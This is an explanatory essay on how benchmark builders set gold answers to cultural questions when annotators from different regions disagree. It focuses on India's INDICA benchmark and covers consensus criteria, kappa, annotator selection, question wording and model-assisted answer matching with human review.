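# Setting gold-standard answers to cultural questions when annotators come from different regions

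## Why cultural questions need a rule for the correct answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers use to measure what a language model knows or can do. Its builders store a gold answer with each question, which they treat as correct when they score a model. Anyone can work out the gold answer to a sum, but people from different places may answer a question about everyday customs differently, and each may be right about where they live. The builders therefore need a rule for which answers count as correct.

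In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked people from five regions of India, "What is the most common gift given to new parents?" People in the North answered jewelry, those in the South bangles, those in the East and West clothes, and those in Central India jewelry and sweets. The question comes from INDICA, a benchmark of 515 questions about everyday life in India. INDICA stores a separate gold answer for each region whose annotators (the people who answer the questions) agree with one another.

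Suppose a model answers "clothes", which matches the East's gold answer but not the North's. If the builders keep one answer for the whole country and choose the one that the most regions gave, the gold answer is "clothes", and the model gets full marks even though three of the five regions gave other answers. If they keep only the questions on which every region agrees, they drop this one, and the model's answer has no effect on its score.

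### No outside authority

Unlike an examiner giving an ordinary test, an anthropologist in the field usually doesn't know the correct answers beforehand. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) pointed out in *Culture as Consensus* that these answers are one of the things the fieldwork has to discover. They proposed using agreement between people as evidence of which answers are correct. Tennis players, for example, will agree with each other about the rules of tennis more than non-players will, because the players draw on the same knowledge while the others guess. They also cite fieldwork by the anthropologist Boster, who walked Aguaruna villagers through their gardens and asked them to name each manioc plant. The people who agreed most with their neighbors also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again.

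The argument assumes that everyone questioned shares one culture, so that a single answer key applies to them all. Romney and colleagues state this as their first assumption. It fails when the annotators come from regions with different customs. The most frequent answer may then just be the answer of the region with the most annotators, or of the region whose annotators answer most alike.

An official source can settle some questions about daily life. One INDICA question is whether tinted windows are allowed on vehicles, and which vehicles most often have them. A traffic code could answer the first part, whatever the annotators think. INDICA's builders set out to exclude such institutional facts, but they seem to have missed this one. No law determines which gifts people give new parents. A large household survey could count the gifts, but that would still mean asking people, only more of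 them. Madhusudan and colleagues therefore describe their regional answers as knowledge shared within their sample, "not objective truths".

Agreement among annotators is also weaker evidence of a correct answer than it seems. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. They argue that agreement is one sign of reliability (a repeated measurement would give the same result), but that teams wrongly treat it as proof of validity (the measurement is correct). Annotators can agree because they all misread a question in the same way. Five people from one region might also agree on a custom they know from films when their neighbors do something else.

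### Three criteria

INDICA applies three tests of agreement, and an invented example shows how they differ. In the example, three regions have five annotators each, and the threshold for a gold answer is four annotators in agreement.

| Question | Region A | Region B | Region C | Within-region consensus | Inter-region agreement | Universal agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do guests take off their shoes at the door? | yes 5 | yes 4, no 1 | yes 5 | all three regions | all three pairs | yes |
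| What do guests bring to a housewarming? | sweets 4, money 1 | a plant 5 | bread 4, sweets 1 | all three regions | no pair | no |
| What do people eat for breakfast on a day off? | bread 2, porridge 2, eggs 1 | bread 2, eggs 2, porridge 1 | porridge 2, bread 1, eggs 1, noodles 1 | no region | no pair | no |

A region reaches *within-region consensus* on a question when enough of its annotators, here four of five, give the same answer. That answer becomes the region's gold answer. On the breakfast question, no answer gets more than two votes in any region, so no region has a gold answer.

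*Inter-region agreement* means that two regions share an answer. INDICA compares gold answers, and by that measure every pair of regions agrees about shoes and no pair agrees about housewarmings. Comparing individual annotators instead would give a finer result. Four people in Region A and one in Region C said sweets, so 4 of the 25 possible pairings between the two regions match.

*Universal agreement* requires every region in the study to have a gold answer, and all these answers to be the same. Only the shoe question qualifies. "Universal" covers only the regions studied, so if the study added a Region D where guests keep their shoes on, no question in the table would qualify.

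So the same 45 individual answers yield six gold answers under the first criterion, three agreeing pairs under the second and one shared answer under the third. The real gift question falls between the two upper rows of the table. East and West agree on clothes, which satisfies inter-region agreement for that pair, but the five regions together do not agree. (Whether "bangles" ought to count as "jewelry" depends on the matching rule, the rule for deciding when two differently worded answers are the same. The invented answers avoid that problem.)

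Other benchmarks treat the same votes differently. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also requires four votes of five, and drops any question on which no answer gets that many. *BLEND* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) accepts a model's answer if any annotator gave it. The breakfast question has three correct answers in Region A under *BLEND*'s rule and none under a four-of-five rule.

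### Why annotators disagree

The housewarming and breakfast questions each have 15 answers, which split five, five, four and one when pooled across regions. The housewarming split comes from a real regional difference, but the breakfast split comes from variation within every region. Questions with real regional differences call for separate gold answers. INDICA's question about harvest festival games is a clear example, with jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, in the South and kite flying in Central India.

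Annotators from the same region often disagree. In BLEND, which has five annotators per question, the most popular answer gets 3.16 votes on average, below a threshold of four. Recruiting locals does not eliminate this disagreement. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that people agreed least when they judged scenarios from their own country, and suggests that familiarity makes a norm feel more negotiable.

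Distinguishing regional differences from individual ones requires several annotators per region. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) asked native Arabic speakers from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria to rate the cultural appropriateness of models' responses from 1 to 5 and to justify each rating. On the most contested items, the ratings split between 1 and 5, with coherent reasons on both sides. Each response had only three annotators, typically from three different regions, so a split on a single item could reflect a difference between the regions or just between those three people.

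A third cause is annotator error, because people misread questions, get tired and guess. Myung and colleagues had reviewers remove nonsensical answers from annotators who had misunderstood the question, and they replaced each "I don't know" with an answer from someone else. To discourage guessing, Chiu and colleagues let annotators say that they lacked the knowledge to answer. Harvey and colleagues distinguish a related problem they call identity, where the annotator does not belong to the target population. Someone who grew up outside a region may be the wrong person to ask about it, even if they answer carefully.

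Finally, the question may be ambiguous. An early draft of one INDICA question read "When visiting new parents, what gift is typically brought?" One annotator could take that to mean anything a visitor brings, and another the main present from the family. The revised question asks for the most common gift. A clear question can also have several true answers. Asked what utensil people in China usually use, one annotator may say chopsticks and another a spoon, though each would accept the other's answer. Chiu and colleagues let annotators select more than one option, and at least two answers reached the four-vote threshold on 142 of their 1,696 questions.

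Disagreements with different causes need different remedies, so misjudging the cause can lead to the wrong one. Retraining or removing annotators helps with error but does not fix a badly worded question. Harvey and colleagues describe earlier research in which managers treated all low agreement as error, rejected large numbers of annotators and declined to pay them. Asking the same person the same question again later can help identify errors, because a careless answer should often change while a settled view should not. Yet Harvey and colleagues report that just 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research measure this consistency.

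*Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly separates systematic from random variation. A regional custom is systematic, so five new annotators from the region should reproduce it. Adding annotators helps much less when individuals differ in stable ways. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) modeled labeling errors under two definitions. Much of the error came from ambiguous items when labels were compared with one shared answer, but it came mainly from stable differences between annotators when labels were compared with each annotator's own later assessment. The paper gives these stable differences as a reason to doubt that more or better data would resolve the disagreement.

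### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of comparisons in which two annotators give the same answer. If four of five annotators agree, six of the ten possible pairs match, so percent agreement is 60% even though 80% of the annotators chose the most common answer.

On the invented housewarming question, 22 of the 30 pairs of annotators from the same region match (73%). On the breakfast question, only 5 of the 30 do (17%). But when all 15 annotators are pooled, 26 of the 105 pairs match on each question, or about 25%. A builder who looked only at the pooled figure would judge the two questions equally bad and discard both, losing three good regional answers to the housewarming question.

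Percent agreement has another weakness, which shows up when one answer dominates. Suppose two annotators each answer 200 yes-or-no questions about local customs, and each says yes to 180 of them, or 90%. They both say yes to 165 and both say no to 5, so they agree on 170, or 85%. But two people who said yes 90% of the time without reading the questions would also agree often. Both would say yes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both no with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, which makes an expected agreement of 0.82. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar measure of chance-corrected agreement, takes the agreement beyond that level as a share of the most that was possible:

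κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.17

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Negative values mean less than that.

The kappa of 0.17 is low largely because so many of the answers were yes, so it doesn't show that the two annotators know little about local customs. Chance alone explains most of their agreement, and kappa measures only agreement beyond chance, so a few disagreements lower it sharply. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give a real case from veterinary medicine in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog should breed. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, but the agreement expected by chance was 86%, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that the 53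 agreed cases split almost evenly between yes and no, kappa rose to 0.77 with the same percent agreement.

The low value was still somewhat informative. The examiners agreed on only one of the eight dogs to which at least one of them said no. Likewise, the two invented annotators agree on just 5 of the 35 questions to which at least one of them said no. For a benchmark of customs, it makes sense to report both figures and how often each answer occurs.

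Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha is another popular measure. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures and note that nobody has settled what value is good enough. These measures describe how consistent a group of annotators is over a set of questions, but they don't pick a gold answer, so the builder still has to choose the criterion for one.

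### One answer per country

Most cultural benchmarks that divide people by geography do so by country, and they usually keep one answer per country. Myung and colleagues observed in 2024 that most research on language models' cultural knowledge works at the national level. *Cultural Authenticity* (2026), which measures how much weight people give to different facets of their culture, has a single profile for India alongside profiles for eight other countries. For *CultureMINE* (2026), Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues surveyed over 375 papers and recorded what each one used as a stand-in for culture. The stand-ins included languages as well as countries.

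*Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both using the nation as the unit and treating a majority vote as the truth. Each practice appeared in six of the benchmarks examined, and only CDEval combined the two.

Some earlier cultural benchmarks distinguish groups within countries, so Madhusudan and colleagues go a little too far when they criticize such benchmarks in general for treating countries as uniform. BLEND includes West Java, Assam and Northern Nigeria as separate regions, and Chiu and colleagues sought out narrower groups, such as residents of Wales, when a question concerned them. But neither BLEND nor Chiu and colleagues asked the same questions in every part of a single country, which is necessary to find out how widely a national answer holds within it. INDICA did so for India, and all five of its regions gave the same answer on 52 of the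 132 questions for which each region had a gold answer.

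## Choosing the regions, the annotators and the wording

For INDICA, Madhusudan and colleagues divided India into North, South, East, West and Central, and recruited five people for each region through Prolific, an online platform where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each annotator had to have spent more than half their life in that region. All 25 answered the same 611 questions in their own words during October and November 2025, giving 15,275 answers.

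Each annotator completed 41 forms of up to 15 questions. A form took 20 to 67 minutes, so the full survey took about 14 to 46 hours, paid at $8 an hour. The researchers added attention checks and looked for AI-written answers.

The researchers chose their subjects from the Outline of Cultural Materials, a catalogue of more than 700 subcategories that anthropologists use to compare societies. They picked 18 subcategories in eight domains, from food and festivals to finance and traffic. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate eight to ten topics for each subcategory and kept 39 in all. For each topic, they wrote a few seed questions, had GPT-4 generate more in the same style, and then removed the ambiguous and redundant ones by hand.

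The prompt for GPT-4 specified topics on which at least 70% of a cultural group would agree. GPT-4 could only estimate agreement, but this requirement made shared customs a more likely subject for the questions. INDICA's consensus rates therefore apply to questions of this kind and might be lower for everyday life in general.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Madhusudan and colleagues took their five regions from earlier Indian research, citing two medical reviews, one of blood groups and one of neural tube defects (a type of birth defect). A division that works for blood groups may not match differences in food or festivals. The South alone covers five states and three territories, whose languages include Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. The north-eastern states have no separate region, although BLEND gave one of them, Assam, its own group.

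Some of the South's gold answers seem to reflect a single state. The gold answer for its harvest festival game is jallikattu, and one of those for times when discounts are offered is the festival of Pongal. Both belong mainly to Tamil Nadu, while people in Kerala have a different harvest festival, Onam. At least four of the South's five annotators must have named jallikattu. Perhaps most of them came from Tamil Nadu, or people from neighboring states named the most famous game they knew. The paper describes the annotators only by region, so we can't tell. Either way, a model that correctly described a harvest game from Kerala would get no credit.

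The authors acknowledge that the South combines distinct languages, cuisines and festival traditions, but say they could not recruit enough annotators for a finer division within their budget. At the stated rate, the 25 annotators earned about $2,700 to $9,200 in total. Five annotators for each of India's 28 states and eight territories would make 180 people and cost roughly $20,000 to $66,000. That is expensive but feasible for a research project, so recruitment may be harder than funding. For example, Lakshadweep, a southern territory, is a small group of islands, and few of its residents are likely to take online surveys for foreign universities.

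Another option is to draw the boundaries by language. *RegioZH* (2026), a benchmark of regional varieties of Chinese, recruited three annotators familiar with each variety. Grouping by language suits *RegioZH* because it tests the meaning of regional expressions. The same approach would split South India into at least four groups. But gifts and wedding clothes may not follow language as closely as expressions do, and a Tamil-speaking group would still mix villagers with people from Chennai.

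### Who counts as belonging

INDICA's residence rule counts the years someone has lived in a region, regardless of how recent they are. A 30-year-old who left Kolkata at 18 and has lived in London ever since qualifies as an annotator for the East, while a 50-year-old who moved to Kolkata at 30 does not, even though the 50-year-old probably knows the city's present customs better.

The Londoner is a realistic case because Prolific does not list India as a supported country, but Indians who live in a supported country can join. Some participants do live in India, however. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) also recruited through Prolific and obtained valid responses from 73 people living there. Madhusudan and colleagues do not report where their annotators lived at the time. Even those in India may be unusual. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing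 Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) warns that Indians on Prolific may know American culture better than the average Indian, because they do online tasks for international clients.

Rural people are harder to reach. *Online Authentication Habits of Indian Users* (2025) reports difficulty recruiting them for a survey, even with payment. Of the survey's 90 participants, 80% were men and only one came from the north-east. Madhusudan and colleagues accept that their annotators may be disproportionately English-speaking and digitally connected, and that other Indians' customs may differ.

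Other dataset builders apply stricter rules. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) required annotators to have ten years' residence and two parents native to the country, and used only two annotators per country. *VideoNorms* (2025) used three from China and three from the United States, all of whom had lived there since birth and described themselves as monocultural. These six were certainly locals, but they were all in their twenties and had a bachelor's degree, and people that similar may agree with each other more than the wider population of their country does.

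The risk with a loose rule is that the groups differ in something other than place. *JuICE* (2026) required annotators to have spent half their lives in the country, much as INDICA does, and recruited 10 to 14 people for each of four countries. Thirteen of the 14 annotators from Bangladesh were men, and nine of the ten from South Korea were women. If those two groups disagreed about who cooks at home, gender might explain it as well as nationality.

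Religion, caste and class could do the same in INDICA. Suppose a religious minority makes up a fifth of a region's population. If the builders drew five people from that region at random, they would have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of drawing nobody from the minority. If they drew one minority member, the other four people could still set the gold answer without that person's agreement. INDICA includes questions about what people offer to deities and what a bride wears. On such questions, two neighbors of different religions may well differ more than two people of the same religion from different regions.

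The authors acknowledge that customs within a region may also vary with religion, caste, gender and whether people live in a city or a village, and leave this to future work. They still maintain that their findings "conclusively demonstrate" that India is not culturally uniform, and that only the scale of the variation remains open. The first claim is hard to dispute, since bull-taming and kite flying are plainly different games. The amount of regional variation is less certain because, with five people per region, some of the differences may come from who happened to be in each group.

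### How many people, and how many questions each

Five annotators per group is a common choice. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) used five for each of 12 countries. Annotators had to be "nationally or ethnically affiliated" with the culture, which is looser than INDICA's rule because it doesn't require residence. They read short scenes and judged whether an AI system showed a certain behavior, such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. Each of the 60 annotators judged 31 scenes, for a total of 1,860 labels.

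INDICA asked everyone the same questions, so a difference between North and South cannot come from the questions themselves. Ayad and colleagues had a language model rewrite the scenes for each country. This makes the scenes more natural to the annotators, but when annotators in two countries give different verdicts, the scenes may be the reason. They also acknowledge that using countries as a stand-in for cultures is a limitation.

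*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) draws on a much larger survey, which covered 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants answered in a local language and rated how appropriate various behaviors were in various situations. Each society had about 280 participants on average, but each scenario received a median of 54 ratings within a society, so most people rated only some of the 150 scenarios.

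Even this survey was not representative. On average, 70% of a society's participants were students, and the mean age was 28. The researchers could check how much that mattered because they had also asked about values that nationally representative surveys cover. Across societies, the survey's averages correlated with the representative ones at 0.73 to 0.85, depending on the value. A regional benchmark could run the same check by including a few questions from a national household survey.

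INDICA could also have used 25 annotators per region, each answering a fifth of the questions (about 122). Every question would still get five answers, and the total pay would be the same. Each person would work for three to nine hours instead of 14 to 46, and nobody's personal habits would affect more than a fifth of the region's answers. However, a builder would have to find 125 people and would have less evidence for judging whether any one of them is reliable.

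### What the question asks for

INDICA begins every question with "In your region" so that annotators answer for the region and not just for themselves. The phrase doesn't specify how large the region is, so someone in Chennai might think of the city, Tamil Nadu or all of South India.

The wording of the seed questions also affects what annotators report. One question asks for the first thing "you do" on entering someone's house. This is a question about habit, and five replies are a very small sample of behavior. Another asks for the most common festival for visiting relatives, so the annotator has to sum up what they have seen other people do. A third asks for the traditional color of a bride's outfit, which can have a well-known answer even if most brides now wear something else.

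This can change the level of consensus a great deal. Suppose that 60% of the households in a region give clothes to new parents, and that 90% of people there know clothes to be the usual gift. Ask five random people what they give, and the chance that at least four say "clothes" is

5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.34.

If annotators are asked what is most common, the same calculation with 0.9 in place of 0.6 gives 0.92. The custom hasn't changed, but the question has gone from probably having no gold answer to almost certainly having one. The second wording is better for a test of shared knowledge, but it leaves the 40% of households who give something else out of the data.

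A builder can also ask annotators to predict how other people would answer. In *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) asked Americans whether YouTube comments on cable news videos offended them, and then had them predict the judgments of people with other political leanings. Republicans agreed with one another more when they predicted others' judgments than when they gave their own, on all three measures of agreement within a group. Democrats also agreed more when they predicted for Independents, but their results were mixed when they predicted for Republicans.

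So asking for a prediction may raise consensus, though not dependably, and people can agree on a wrong prediction. In the same study, Independents predicted the Republicans' ratings better than Democrats did. These raters were predicting the views of people outside their own political group, and people may be better at predicting their neighbors' views. But Pandita and colleagues note that people tend to overestimate how widely their peers share their opinions, so an annotator who is asked what is common may report what their own family does.

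Two further wordings address some of these problems. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) asks language models what portion of people would agree with a norm, with five options from under 1% to over 90%. If human annotators were asked the same question, their answers would separate a custom that nearly everyone follows from one that only a bare majority follows. *Culturally-Aware Conversations* (2025) told annotators to consider "the culture you grew up in". This makes clear which place a migrant should answer for, but a Londoner who grew up in Kolkata would then describe the Kolkata of their childhood.

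Annotators' answers can differ in more ways when they include more detail. Several of INDICA's seed questions ask annotators to be as specific as possible, or ask for two things at once, such as a festival and its traditional dish.

### What low consensus can mean

Annotators in the East reached consensus on 54% of INDICA's questions, against 63% to 69% in the other regions. Madhusudan and colleagues take this to suggest greater diversity within the East, but the region might also be badly drawn. The invented answers below show how these two explanations differ. Five annotators in each of two regions answer five questions, each with two possible answers, x and y.

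| Annotator | Region that joins two areas | Region with mixed habits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x x x x x | y x y x x |
| 2 | x x x x x | y x x y x |
| 3 | x x x x x | x y x y x |
| 4 | y y y y y | x y x x y |
| 5 | y y y y y | x x y x y |

Every question splits three to two in both regions, so neither region has a single gold answer, and percent agreement is 40% in both. A builder who looked only at the rate of consensus would miss how the regions differ. In the first region, annotators 1, 2 and 3 always agree with each other and never with 4 and 5, as they would if a boundary between two cultures ran through the region. In the second region, no two people agree on more than three questions, and redrawing the region's boundary would not help.

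Something other than geography may explain the first pattern. Annotators 4 and 5 might belong to another religion, or be much older. To find out, the builders need to record details such as each annotator's religion, age, state and language.

A badly drawn region can also produce high consensus. If four of the five annotators had come from the first area, all five questions would have had a gold answer, but those answers would have left out the second area's customs. The South's jallikattu answer may be an example of this.

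Even one annotator can cause low consensus. In the region where each annotator has a 90% chance of giving the common answer, at least four of the five agree on 92% of questions. If one of them instead gives the common answer only 30% of the time, because they are careless, have lived elsewhere for years or read the questions differently, the share falls to 74%. This 18-point drop is larger than the gap in consensus between the East and any other region in INDICA, where each region's five annotators answered every question.

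In *CuBEs*, agreement between annotators from the same country ranged from 0.54 in Nigeria to 0.13 in India and 0.10 in France, measured with a form of kappa that counts near misses as partial agreement. Ayad and colleagues suggest that people within some cultures may interpret the behaviors differently from one another. That may be so, but the scores are hard to compare across countries, because each country had its own scenes and only about five annotators, and kappa also depends on how often each answer occurs.

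The most direct check for the East would be to ask five new people the same questions. If consensus rose to the level of the other regions, the original five annotators would be the likely cause of the low consensus. If it stayed low, the builders could look at who agreed with whom and which states they came from to see whether the East should be treated as one region.

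## Deciding whether two answers are the same

INDICA's annotators answered in their own words, so someone has to decide which answers match before counting whether four out of five agree. "Raksha Bandhan", "Rakshabandhan" and "rakhi" refer to the same festival, but a program that compared them letter by letter would count three different answers. Madhusudan and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, make a preliminary decision in each case. Two of the authors then checked its decisions against the raw answers.

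To find consensus within a region, GPT-4o first discarded responses that didn't answer the question. For a question about what people eat at festivals, it would keep "sweets" and discard "celebration". It then extracted the concept from each remaining response, meaning the part that answers the question. If an annotator is asked how people offer food to a deity and writes that they offer it by putting it on a clean plate, the concept is "putting it on a clean plate", because "food is offered" only repeats the question. GPT-4o then merged spelling variants and synonyms, and counted the responses that mentioned each concept. A concept mentioned in at least four of the five responses became a gold answer.

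A response that mentions two concepts counts toward both, so a region can have two gold answers to one question. This is probably why the South's gold answers for when shops offer discounts are "Diwali & Pongal".

### How much detail to keep

The merging step depends on how much detail the builder wants to keep. Suppose five annotators from one region say what guests bring to a festival meal. (The answers are invented. Laddus are round sweets, kaju katli is a cashew sweet, and "mithai" is Hindi for sweets in general.)

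| Response | Specific concept | General concept |
|---|---|---|
| "Laddus, always homemade" | laddu | sweets |
| "ladoo" | laddu | sweets |
| "Kaju katli from a good shop" | kaju katli | sweets |
| "Mithai" | sweets, kind not stated | sweets |
| "Everyone is happy to see them" | none | none |

At the general level, four of the five annotators say sweets, so "sweets" becomes the gold answer. At the specific level, laddu gets two votes, so the region has no gold answer. Counting "mithai" toward laddu would still give it only three votes.

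The level of detail also affects the comparison between regions. Suppose that in a second region four annotators name rasgulla, a sweet made from curdled milk, and one names something else. At the general level, both regions have the gold answer "sweets" and agree. At the specific level, only the second region has a gold answer, so the question isn't counted when calculating agreement between the two regions. If the first region's gold answer had been laddus, the regions would disagree. Specific concepts therefore tend to produce fewer gold answers than general ones, and those answers differ more between regions.

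Researchers differ in how broadly they group open answers. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews*, a guide to interviews in which people list whatever comes to mind on a topic, recommends three rounds of merging. The first groups "smell" with "smells", the second adds the synonym "scent", and the third adds related things such as "perfume" and "deodorant". In the invented example, the third round creates the consensus on sweets.

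Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) merged answers less readily in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, which extended BLEND to 33 pairings of a language with a culture. They merged "apple" with "apples" but kept "fruit" and "mango" apart. When scoring models, they also did not accept answers merely because the meanings were close, since having a croissant for breakfast is different from having bread. This strictness can reject answers that people would accept. One participating team reported that human raters scored its system's Persian answers 18 percentage points higher than the automatic matching did.

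INDICA compares answers at different levels of detail depending on the subject. Its prompt for comparing regions treats "festival sweets" and "celebratory desserts" as the same, but requires the names of festivals and traditions to match exactly. Pongal and Lohri don't match, although both are harvest festivals, and neither do godh bharai and valaikappu, although both are pregnancy ceremonies. Each choice is reasonable, but together they make food look more uniform across India, and festivals more varied, than a single level of detail would.

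Madhusudan and colleagues say the regional differences they found are "substantive, not linguistic". That is true of jallikattu and kite flying, but the exact-name rule also counts two ceremonies as different if their names differ, before anyone has compared what people do at them.

### Answers that partly overlap

People often give several answers at once, which can make it unclear whether two responses match. *Answer Consolidation* (2022), an earlier attempt to group equivalent answers, gives the example of a sentence that names the San Diego Zoo, Balboa Park and SeaWorld as San Diego's top attractions. It is unclear whether this should count as the same answer as a sentence that names only the zoo.

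INDICA used two different rules to decide whether regions agree. It prompted GPT-4o to count two regions as agreeing if any concept from one is similar to any concept from the other. The human reviewers counted a match only if the two gold answers reflected exactly the same practice. For example, the North's gold answer on fabrics for celebrations is "silk" and the South's is "silk and cotton". These match under the prompt's rule, because silk appears in both, but not under the reviewers' rule.

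The table below applies three matching rules to the regional gold answers for four of Madhusudan and colleagues' example questions, and shows how much the choice of rule matters. The loosest rule also lets a general term match a specific one, so "jewelry" matches "bangles" and "public transport" matches "buses".

| Question | Pairs with two gold answers | Exactly the same practice | Any concept in common | Any in common, and general terms match specific ones |
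|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift for new parents | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Fabrics for celebrations | 6 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Times of year for discounts | 10 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| How pilgrims travel | 10 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 36 | 9 (25%) | 20 (56%) | 26 (72%) |

These questions were chosen to illustrate regional variation, so the percentages don't describe the whole dataset. Agreement on the pilgrim question changes the most between rules. North and Central India answered trains and buses, the South answered on foot, by bus or by car, and the East and West answered public transport, private transport or on foot. Under the strictest rule, only two pairs of regions agree. Under the loosest rule, every pair agrees and the question has universal agreement, because buses fit all five answers.

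The strict rule can turn a small difference in the raw answers into a disagreement between regions. Suppose all five northern annotators mention silk and three add cotton, while all five southern annotators mention silk and four add cotton. Cotton reaches the threshold only in the South, so the gold answers are "silk" and "silk and cotton", and the regions disagree because one more person mentioned cotton. Within each region, GPT-4o would have counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as agreeing, which helps to create a gold answer, but the strict rule treats the same partial overlap as a mismatch between regions.

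The looser rule has a different problem. If one region answers silk, another silk and cotton, and a third only cotton, the second agrees with both of the others, but they don't agree with each other. Every pair can even agree when no single answer is common to all three, as with silk and cotton, cotton and wool, and silk and wool. INDICA's prompt for universal agreement avoids this by requiring at least one concept that all five regions share.

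### What the human review changed

Madhusudan and colleagues report how often the reviewers overrode GPT-4o:

| Judgment | Cases | Agreement according to GPT-4o | Agreement after review | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within-region consensus | 2,540 | 1,607 (63.3%) | 1,605 (63.2%) | 96 | 98 |
| Inter-region agreement | 2,197 | 1,931 (87.9%) | 1,299 (59.1%) | 2 | 634 |
| Universal agreement | 106 | 75 (70.8%) | 49 (46.2%) | 0 | 26 |

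(The totals differ somewhat from those in the paper's main text, which has universal agreement on 52 of 132 questions. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

Within regions, the review changed 194 judgments, or 7.6%. It removed 98 regional gold answers and added 96, so the total fell by only two. A model's score depends on which answers are in the key, so a builder can't tell from the totals alone whether the review was necessary.

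When comparing answers between regions, the reviewers removed 634 of the matches that GPT-4o had found, about a third, and added only two. Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o "over-identified cross-regional consensus". But GPT-4o was told to accept any overlap and the reviewers were not, so some of the removed matches, such as silk with silk and cotton, were correct under its instructions. Madhusudan and colleagues don't report how many of the removed matches were partial overlaps and how many were mistakes. If most were partial overlaps, neighboring regions often share part of a custom, which is a weaker finding than that their customs differ.

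The choice of rule also affects the paper's main conclusion, that everyday cultural knowledge in India is mostly regional. Among questions with a gold answer in all five regions, GPT-4o found a shared concept across all five on 71%, while the reviewers found exactly the same practice on 46%.

Language models make mistakes when judging whether answers mean the same thing. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), two experts scored 100 lists of five answers according to how the answers grouped by meaning, and settled their differences by discussion. A model judge gave the same score as the experts on 66% of the lists and came within one point on 91%. If the score is roughly the size of the largest group, a one-point error can mean counting three matching answers as four, which can decide whether a region has a gold answer.

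Other results look better but come from easier or smaller tests. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that recent models match free-form answers to a reference answer about as reliably as people do, but it used exam questions, where the reference is fixed in advance. *JuICE* used a model to decide whether two annotators had pointed out the same cultural error. A manual check of 50 pairs found no mistakes, but a model that was wrong 5% of the time would still pass such a check about once in 13 tries.

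### The kappa of 1.0

Madhusudan and colleagues report that the two human reviewers agreed perfectly, with a kappa of 1.0, on all three kinds of judgment. They argue that this is plausible because the annotators had already made the cultural judgments by saying what people in their region do. The reviewers only checked whether at least four annotators had said the same thing, a task Madhusudan and colleagues call "meta-annotation".

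The argument works for many answers. A reviewer doesn't need to know India to see that "touching feet" and "feet touching" describe the same gesture. The argument is less convincing for bangles and jewelry. To decide whether those are the same answer, a reviewer has to know whether people who give bangles to new parents think of them as one kind of jewelry among many or as a gift with its own meaning, or else follow a rule that doesn't require that knowledge. Two reviewers who follow the same rule will agree even if the rule is a bad one, so the kappa is evidence only that the reviewers applied their rule consistently.

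The figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of consistency. Both reviewers had co-written the paper, so they probably already understood the criteria in the same way. They also saw GPT-4o's suggestion next to the raw answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), which shares an author, Kabbara, with INDICA, tested such suggestions on groups of five online workers who labeled the themes in quotes from community conversations. All five workers in a group applied only 8% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested when they saw no suggestions, compared with 38% when the interface highlighted those labels in advance. The paper warns that showing several people the same suggestions raises the agreement between them.

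In *Every Answer Matters* (Cheng, Boratko and colleagues, 2024), two experts did a task closer to INDICA's. They independently sorted 100 answers to each question into eight to ten groups, and their agreement was 0.76 on BLANC, a measure on which identical groupings score 1. When they instead checked GPT-4's assignment of answers to existing groups, their agreement was higher, at 0.94, but still not complete. Checking is easier than sorting from scratch, so GPT-4's suggestions may not account for the whole gap.

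The suggestions can't fully explain INDICA's result either, because the reviewers rejected 856 of GPT-4o's judgments and, according to the reported kappa, always rejected the same ones. The three kinds of judgment add up to 4,843 cases. If each reviewer had made a random error just once in 1,000 cases, they would have disagreed about ten times. The paper describes the two reviews as independent and mentions no discussion between the reviewers, so it's unclear how they avoided even these few disagreements.

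### Checking the merging

Kappa is more informative when two people group the raw answers before seeing a model's suggestion or each other's work, and the builder calculates their agreement before they discuss anything. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for identifying speakers' attributes from text, took the first of these steps by showing annotators the model's output only after they had made their own judgments.

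Hiding each answer's region from reviewers would also help. The freelisting guide recommends that the people who merge answers not know who gave them. INDICA's reviewers were looking for regional differences, which could have made them stricter when comparing the North with the South than when comparing two northerners. Without region labels, they would have to judge "silk" and "silk and cotton" the same way in both cases.

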